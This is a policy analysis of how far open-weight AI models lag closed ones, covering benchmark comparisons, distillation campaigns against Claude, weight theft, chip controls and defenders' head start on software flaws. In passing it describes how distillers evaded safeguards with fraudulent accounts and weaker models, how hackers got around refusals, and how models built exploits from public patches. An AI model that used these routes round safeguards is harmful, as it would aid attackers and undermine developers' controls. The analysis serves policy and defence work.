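CAISI estimates each model's ability with a method adapted from exam scoring. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI chose the tests before seeing the scores and included some that developers could not have trained on. The results below are for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models.

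| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-run maths contest for schools (public) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing real software, SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, PortBench (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

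Tests on which every model scores about 95% can't reveal a gap, so including several of them in an average makes the models look more equal. The two software tests are more informative. DeepSeek's model trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on the private one, PortBench. Tuning the model for well-known tests would explain the difference, but PortBench may also simply be harder. CAISI's eight-month lag is also between Chinese and US models, which approximates the lag between open and closed models only because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

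Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, distrusts averages for similar reasons. Lambert develops open models at the research institute Ai2 and is a prominent advocate of them, but thinks claims that they are closer than ever to matching the best closed models are overblown. Public benchmarks are easier to fit than the abilities customers value, and an average can hide one very bad result. In February, Lambert saw a steady lag of about six months and thought a future lag of six to nine months most likely, because closed developers keep making new kinds of task possible. Lambert expects open models to stay closer in programming.

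SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, thinks the lag is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and which began the "reasoning" era. In the current era of models that carry out long tasks as agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

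Cloutier and colleagues describe this as a halving with each era, which fits the 4.8-month figure better than the 6-month one. Three eras are also very few data points, and the start date of each is a matter of judgment. A more basic limitation is that closed models keep improving after the first one in each era, so open developers can match that first model sooner each time and still be just as far behind the best closed model.

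Their account of 2025 also conflicts with results from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. Cloutier and colleagues say an updated DeepSeek-R1 closed the gap to o1-preview in May 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open-weight model, including this one, had caught up on WeirdML 11 months after o1-preview appeared. The 2025 analysis covers only 19 tasks of one type and presents its conclusions as tentative. But developers had little reason to tune their models for WeirdML, whereas the tests SemiAnalysis used were among the best known at the time.

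Kimi K3 prompted the same disagreement in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it came first in front-end coding, the building of web pages, on Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. A week later, the two government institutes published their findings on its ability to write exploits. The most cyber-capable models gained full control of the target, by running code of their choice on it, in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, though SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

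Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, a model that completed the attack one time in ten would succeed at about 93% of steps. A model that completed it seven times in ten, as the best closed model did, would succeed at about 99%. The real steps don't meet those assumptions, but the calculation illustrates how two models can score almost the same on short questions and very differently on a day-long task.

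A developer's safeguards can distort comparisons too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Z.ai's own test results, in which GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. Fable 5's filters usually pass hacking requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so if Z.ai tested the public version, some of the scores listed for Fable 5 may be Opus 4.8's. CAISI had the American developers' filters switched off for its ability tests, so its results better reflect what the models themselves can do.

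The three-month figure therefore describes the lag in public test scores in December 2026 reasonably well, but it is a poor estimate of how long a dangerous ability takes to spread. For hacking, Epoch's estimate of six to seven months is the better starting point, though an open-weight model may occasionally succeed at a given attack sooner.

### Models that only their developers have

All of these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available to outsiders, usually the general public, but developers have their models earlier. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the launch of Fable 5. Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that launch, so the lag would be 289 days, or more than nine months, if counted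 from the assumed end of training.

This calculation gives a high-end estimate of the hidden lag, since a developer may keep improving a model between the end of the main training and its release. Open-weight developers also hold their models before publishing them, and if they wait as long as closed developers do, the lag between the two groups' private achievements is the same as the lag between their releases. But outsiders can't use an open-weight model until its weights are public, so the longer figure is the right measure of how long a closed developer had an ability before everybody else.

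For the defenders in Project Glasswing, the lag is counted from April, when Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, which measures how well they write exploits for flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, a closed model on general sale. Mythos Preview scored 57%. A comparison of public models alone would have shown a gap of 20 percentage points at that stage, when the gap to the restricted model was 36.

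The more closed developers withhold their best models, the less accurately the lag behind publicly released models measures their real lead. During Anthropic's pause on general releases, open-weight developers can catch up with the models it already sells while its private ones continue to improve. If other closed developers paused as well, the measured lag would shrink even if their real lead were growing. The public could then first get a new capability from an open-weight model, months after closed developers had it privately.

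## What lengthens and shortens the lag

An ability that first appears in a closed model can reach open-weight models in four ways. Other developers can discover the method themselves or read about it, wait until they can afford the training, train on the closed model's answers, or obtain stolen weights. Metered access can make it harder to train on the answers, as long as nobody steals the weights, but it can't stop a competitor from discovering the same method or training more cheaply.

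### Published methods and independent discovery

When OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the reasoning that the model writes out before answering, and published little about the training. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a paper explaining how to train a model to reason by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for correct ones. Other open-weight developers could then use the method without access to OpenAI's model.

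Even this example is disputed, because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning. Outsiders often can't tell whether a lab discovered a method or copied it. Competitors also learn from a launch, even when access is metered, because once they have seen a model do something, they know that research in that direction can pay off.

Closed developers can lengthen the lag by publishing less. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They think advances in these areas now spread mainly through leaks, parallel work and employees who change companies. Chinese developers have kept publishing. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert judges from their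 papers that they are excellent at reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind R1, despite a shortage of chips. Their skill is good evidence that they could make much of their progress alone, but it doesn't show how much they did make alone.

### Falling training costs

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, because chips do more computation per dollar and better algorithms need less of it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown write performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on computing, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time, so more developers can afford to reach a given level (the access effect), and each developer, including the leaders,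 gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by three quarters each year, and that a leading developer spends $1 billion on each model while a smaller one spends $250 million. A level that costs the leader $1 billion to reach in 2026 costs $250 million in 2027, so the smaller developer reaches it a year later. By then, the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would have cost $4 billion in 2026, so the smaller developer continues to reach each level a year after the leader.

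If both budgets stay constant, the lag in years is log(R) ÷ log(c), where R is the leader's budget divided by the follower's and c is the factor by which costs fall each year. Here both are 4, so the lag is one year. If the leader doubled its budget every year from 2026 while the follower's stayed the same, the lag would grow by four months a year. The lag would be shorter if costs fell faster.

Leaders have raised their spending faster than others, and Pilz and colleagues expect this to extend the leaders' advantage for some time. Leaders may also keep their best algorithms secret, so that their costs fall faster than followers' costs. But on some tasks performance has a ceiling, which lets followers catch up. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds little. The same applies to a dangerous task that weaker models can already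 do reliably.

There is strong evidence that costs fall, and metering has no effect on that decline. A frontier developer can slow progress by this route only by keeping its efficiency improvements secret.

### Distillation: what Anthropic reports

Companies routinely use distillation, or training one model on another's answers, to make cheaper versions of their own models. Closed developers' terms of service generally forbid customers from using it to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

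In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies used resellers that spread requests over networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. While Anthropic was watching MiniMax's campaign, it released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

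Anthropic next alleged, in a letter to senators and White House officials, that operators linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (The Next Web, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*).

The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) were much larger. They cover different periods, and Alibaba's total overlaps with the one in the June letter.

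| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
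| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic also said that SenseTime had bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors, and that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models. Resellers get around identity checks, and can also record every conversation and sell the records.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as coming from their own models, and saved exchanges for training. Some people who tried Kimi or DeepSeek through the companies' own services may therefore have been judging Claude's answers. This would not have affected testers who ran the downloaded weights themselves.

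### What the accused say

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, accused the company of targeting Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

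Xia's dates are slightly misleading, because Fable 5 had also been on sale for about three days in June. A developer can add distilled data late in training, so 18 days might be enough to improve a nearly finished model, though not to build one. In its September account, Anthropic describes Moonshot as extracting reasoning from Claude's Opus models, and describes only Z.ai as targeting Fable. The published evidence is therefore stronger for the charge that Moonshot copied from Claude than for the charge that K3 came from Fable.

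*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside the company also objected in July that the US government had not shown evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and a double standard, and asserted that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. The ministry also presented the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as a sign of China's own strength. Anthropic instead attributes China's rapid progress in significant part to extraction from American models, and a short interval is consistent with either explanation.

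In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a June article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. He called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when they wrote the article.

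Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it has an interest here because it competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter chip controls. But its accounts are specific. It used data attached to the requests to trace some of the traffic to researchers at companies it named, and in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own services. This is fairly strong evidence that the extraction happened on a large scale, though much weaker evidence about how much it improved the resulting models.

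### How much distillation can explain

Lambert doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' progress. Responding to the February figures, he thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He took the larger campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, he estimated that the two had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Ai2's open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion in a comparable stage of training, so the amount they collected was enough to make a meaningful difference.

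By September, the quantities were much larger. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks were about 80 times the number in Anthropic's February report. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Not all of that was training data, because Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and other companies used it to grade answers and clean data. Still, the scale makes it unlikely that distillation was a side experiment by small teams.

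Lambert's other objections don't depend on the quantities. Data from a stronger model can unexpectedly make the model trained on it worse, so using it well takes research. Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts at a task. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing. A developer with only Claude's answers would still lack much of what goes into a leading model.

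The history of the lag also suggests that distillation is not the main reason for the Chinese developers' progress. If it were, the lag should have shrunk as distillation increased, but Epoch AI's estimates of the lag rose slightly. Distillation may, however, have only offset the closed developers' growing advantage in chips. The May-to-July distillation campaigns also came too late to affect models released in the spring, such as Kimi K2.6.

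Distillation probably saves Chinese developers the most time on skills that a closed model has only just acquired, such as using software tools over a long task, and less once several models have them. Anthropic says its own experiments show that distilled reasoning can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. If so, filters that block dangerous questions can't fully stop those abilities from spreading. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation cuts from the lag, and Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure it.

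### Countermeasures

Anthropic's defences against copying mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which is more useful for training other models than its final answers. A model that Anthropic trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, according to Wallstreetcn. Showing customers only a summary therefore removes part of the benefit of copying. Measuring how much remains would also require a score for the same model trained without Claude's output.

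In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) described further measures that restrict how some customers can reuse or alter past reasoning, detect extraction attempts with classifiers, and make repeated attempts more expensive. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It says that the classifiers wrongly flag fewer than one request in a thousand, and that it has lost meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by refusing to serve distillers.

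Early evidence from Anthropic suggested that these methods had cut the "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" by 90 to 99% (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Copying of final answers may have fallen less. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so the figures would look better if a distiller found a new way to hide. A 90% reduction would still leave a campaign the size of Alibaba's with roughly a tenth of the data it harvested before.

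Z.ai's behaviour before it released GLM-5.3 is better evidence that metering can work, but it also shows the limits. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. GLM-5.3 went on to lead open-weight models in Epoch AI's cyber comparison. One company's defences may delay a competitor very little if the competitor can copy an equally good model elsewhere. For this reason, Anthropic has urged other developers, platforms and hosting companies to adopt similar defences.

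The law does little to help closed developers prevent distillation. As of June, US export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Closed developers could stop offering programming interfaces and let people use their best models only inside their own products. Lambert thinks no leading company will risk that soon, because customers want the interfaces.

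### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. But the well-documented cases are leaks by people with legitimate access. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted them online. In early 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had supplied for early use. Neither model matched the best closed models of its time.

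Theft shortens the lag for the public only if the thief publishes the model. A state that stole a frontier model would probably keep it secret, so comparing public models would not reveal the theft.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, identified 38 kinds of attack, including bribing employees, exploiting unknown software flaws and breaking into buildings. It also defined five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, the middle one should stop organised criminals and many insiders, and the highest should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them. RAND thought that reaching the highest level would take years and require help from national security agencies. It recommended that developers meanwhile keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access to them. Anthropic and Google install models at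 some customers' sites, which creates more copies and makes protecting the hardware more important.

Developers claim protection well short of RAND's highest level. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had strengthened security against criminal groups, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers. It did not claim to stop the most sophisticated state operations or insiders with special access. One of its defences limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A thief who can copy only one megabyte per second unnoticed would need more than 11 days to steal a one-terabyte file, which gives the company time to catch the theft. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model partly to improve security, which suggests it considered its existing protection insufficient for that model.

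### Chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The restrictions lengthen the lag mainly by limiting how much computing power Chinese developers can get. In the invented example above, halving the smaller developer's computing power would add six months to its lag.

The US Commerce Department relaxed its restrictions on selling AI chips to China in January 2026. Until then, its default was to refuse licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Under the new rule, it considers such sales case by case if the chip is below set limits on processing power and memory speed, which Nvidia's newer chips exceed. By the rule's measure, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under earlier limits.

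A seller must show that exporting the chips won't cause shortages for American customers, and the total computing power of a product shipped to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The buyer must not use them for military purposes and must screen remote users. The government collects a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country for testing.

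Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese companies would remain dependent on American technology and that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, would lose revenue. Critics replied that demand in China exceeds what Huawei can make, so H200s would add to Chinese-made chips rather than replace them. They also doubted that the conditions could be enforced, since American officials can't easily inspect a Chinese data centre, and a commercial cloud company could serve the army. Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is overblown, but the critics are right that the sales would tend to shorten the lag. If the chips arrive in large numbers, Chinese developers can train larger models, run more experiments and do more reinforcement learning.

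The restrictions have not kept Chinese developers from producing the best open-weight models. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the rules, and the United States did not ban its sale to China until October 2023. So V3, which people often cite as proof that the restrictions failed, shows what a skilled team can do with chips it could buy legally, not what it can do without good chips. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centres abroad.

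Chinese developers have described the chip shortage as a serious constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the company's computing power, while American competitors could devote far more to research. These statements suggest that the restrictions have slowed Chinese developers, although a company that wants more chips has an incentive to blame its lag on the shortage.

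Chip restrictions and distillation also affect each other. Lambert describes access to an American model as a way to get computing power, because the model's operator runs the chips that produce the training data. He thinks a Chinese company can get into a forbidden service far more easily than it can smuggle and install tens of thousands of chips. The restrictions therefore make distillation more attractive. Anthropic points out that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, so the restrictions limit how much a company can do with what it copies. If Anthropic's October measures hold and other American developers adopt similar ones, the chip shortage should hurt Chinese companies more and the lag should lengthen. Large imports of H200s would tend to shorten it.

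Restrictions on the chips China can buy don't apply to open-weight developers in the United States. Amazon, for example, faced none when it trained Ergo. An American company that already had a frontier model could reduce the lag to zero by publishing its weights, whatever chips China could buy.

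## What a delay of some months is worth

By late 2026, criminals could download a model with a given hacking ability roughly half a year after a leading company first had one. Supporters of metered access mostly accept that they can't prevent this. They argue that the wait is still useful, for four reasons that build on one another:

1. Metering lets defenders use a new ability before attackers can.
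2. Open-weight models reach the same ability some months later.
3. Defenders can use those months to remove the weaknesses that the ability would help attackers exploit.
4. Attacks then do less harm, even though everyone ends up with the ability.

UK AISI measures the lag for the same reason, calling it "preparation time" for defenders. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called it an "adaptation buffer": a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She was arguing against trying to contain dangerous models indefinitely, because any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares such attempts to nuclear inspection in a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment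 plants, but would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restricting the spread of advanced AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, and that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. Toner still favours short delays. She thinks society can lengthen the buffer by releasing open equivalents later and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, but she doesn't claim it will be long enough. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release.

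### The lag and the speed of repair

How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders repair vulnerable systems. Suppose, for illustration, that they repair half of the remaining ones every h months. If open-weight models catch up after L months, the share still vulnerable will be 2^(−L/h).

| Time to repair half of what remains | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 6 months |
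|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25% | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 63% | 50% |
| 12 months | 79% | 71% |

Only the ratio of L to h matters, so repairing twice as fast protects as many systems as doubling the lag. This helps defenders, who have more control over their own repairs than over the release dates of Chinese models.

The formula is too optimistic in some ways. The average hides organisations that are slow to repair their systems, and criminals can look for these. If half of all systems have a repair time of one month and the other half of twelve, 36% remain vulnerable after six months, nearly all of them in the slow half. Another six months would reduce this only to 25%.

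An attacker also needs only one way in. If a company's network has ten independent weak points and each has a 12.5% chance of remaining unrepaired, the chance that at least one remains is 74%. Repairs at that rate make attacks harder but leave most such networks open to a persistent attacker.

The formula also assumes that repair speeds up when there is more to repair. A team that can fix 200 flaws a month fixes 1,200 of 2,000 reported flaws in six months, which leaves 40% unfixed. If AI doubles the number of reports and the team stays the same size, 70% remain unfixed.

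The lag is also longer for some defenders than for others. Anthropic gave its first Glasswing partners Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, treats that release as the end of the head start and says that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". By that measure, the first partners had between four and five months, while the organisations that Anthropic admitted in June had less than three.

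### What Glasswing found, and how much got repaired

Mythos Preview did give the partners a capability that others lacked. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that the model was around seven months ahead of the trend. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits, which is a different skill from finding flaws. Models on general sale could already do much of the work of finding flaws.

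After one month, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic had surveyed only some partners, and it expected the true impact to be at least five times as large.

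Finding a flaw protects people only once someone repairs it. Anthropic's May update gives no total for the partners' repairs, but some partners fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. Both companies employ the people who maintain their code.

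Many open-source projects rely on volunteers, and their record is much worse. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects and publishes a running count of reported and patched flaws in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 22 May, it had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 that they had patched. The later figures in this table come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck.

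| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found in open-source code | Marked as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Dividing the number of fixes by the number of findings would be unfair, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of 8 October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, and that the company said a shortage of reviewers was holding it back.

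The 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May are a fairer test. Even if all 202 fixes listed on 8 September came from that group, maintainers had repaired only 13% of it after three and a half months. At that rate, repairing half would take about 18 months. The true rate is probably faster, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Garrity has traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice as many as Anthropic's list marks as fixed. But even with twice as many fixes, repairing half would take about eight months, and 59% of the flaws would still be open after a six-month lag. Anthropic's much shorter figure, an average of two weeks to patch a serious bug, can include only bugs that somebody has patched.

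Maintainers were already overloaded, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic has since offered a scanner that maintainers can use on request, checking the results themselves, and has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

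Garrity doubts that the flaws matter much, since attackers have exploited only two of the 442. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches "weird" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but outsiders then cannot check how serious the flaws are. The low rate of exploitation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it mostly reflects months when few attackers had a model that could build exploits, and it covers published flaws, many of which have fixes. It does not show how attackers would use thousands of unpatched flaws once such models were cheap.

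Nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would have found on their own. Glasswing's figures show that restricted access led to the discovery of a very large number of flaws and that companies with paid staff can fix them quickly, but they do not support the assumption that defenders in general can use a few months well.

Fixing software flaws doesn't always require a restricted model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, then on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code, nearly ten times as many fixes as Anthropic's open-source effort recorded in over seven months. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to these customers having control over the software they were repairing.

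### From a published fix to an exploit

After a developer writes a fix, users still have to install it. Until they do, attackers can use the fix to find the flaw by comparing the old and new code. Programmers call this interval the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take expertise that few people had.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could do this. Given 18 recent Firefox security patches, the model built eight working exploits. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. According to SecurityWeek, it finished all eight Windows exploits within 18 hours. Windows patches typically take seven days to go out to 90% of the devices in a managed fleet.

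In October, Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could also exploit the patch gap. Mozilla publishes the code for its fixes before it ships them to users. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the researchers gave the model only information that was public on the release date, and up to 48 hours to work in an offline copy of the environment. It produced a working attack web page for each version. A user only had to open the page for it to read a file from their computer and send it to the attacker. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Similar attempts against Chrome failed.

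The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including the cost of building the test environment, so a beginner couldn't have repeated it for $1,000. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. They ran their attacks in a laboratory, and real attackers would also have to lure people to the page and avoid detection.

The experiment still reveals a weakness in the case for a delay. Attacks on the most recent versions needed an unpublished flaw as well as the fixes. Mozilla, which had made more visible use of Mythos than almost any other partner, patched that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. Either Mozilla's clean-up in the spring had missed the flaw or programmers had introduced it since. A head start doesn't make software permanently safe, because developers keep adding code.

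Newer models also keep finding flaws that older ones missed. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). A delay can still help, because a browser only needs to be free of the flaws the next open-weight model can find to be safe from it, and defenders with a better model can look for those first. Toner accepts that defenders with newer models may keep this advantage, but doesn't think it is enough without the slower work of getting organisations to adopt the fixes.

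That work is often very slow. Windows users in managed fleets are the best case. If 90% get a patch within seven days, half get it within about two. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* cites Moody's data on organisations more generally. In any given month, close to 40% had a flaw on their network that attackers were known to exploit and that had been open for more than 45 days. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* examined four years of records from 10,000 organisations and found that the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen 6.5-fold, while the shares still open after a week and after a month had also risen. Qualys sells software for managing such repairs, so it benefits from alarming figures, but its data fit the example of the team with a fixed capacity, where more discoveries can mean slower repair.

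Many of the most useful measures therefore don't depend on finding new flaws. Anthropic recommends that organisations require a second proof of identity at login, configure their networks more strictly and keep detailed logs. Developers can also keep a fix private until they are ready to ship it, as Ament and colleagues suggest. Defenders can do all of this without access to a frontier model, although seeing a restricted model's results may lead them to hurry.

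### Attackers with open models

There is less evidence from actual attacks than from tests. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites a security consultant who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals. These discussions show interest, but they don't show that any attack succeeded. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. However, "agent" here may mean only the software that directs a model, so the finding does not establish that the model itself was open-weight.

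On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency for cyber defence, said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with access to other models that resellers had obtained illicitly. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

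The rise began shortly after GLM-5.3 came out, as the four-step argument would predict. But the timing doesn't prove that open-weight models caused it, since the agency also blames resold access, and other tools improved over the same months. Without a count of attacks by the type of model used, nobody can say how many attacks a longer delay would have prevented.

Price may matter as much as ability. UK AISI compared the cost of long simulated attacks at the developers' advertised prices. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far in the simulation, but that may not matter to an attacker who can run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

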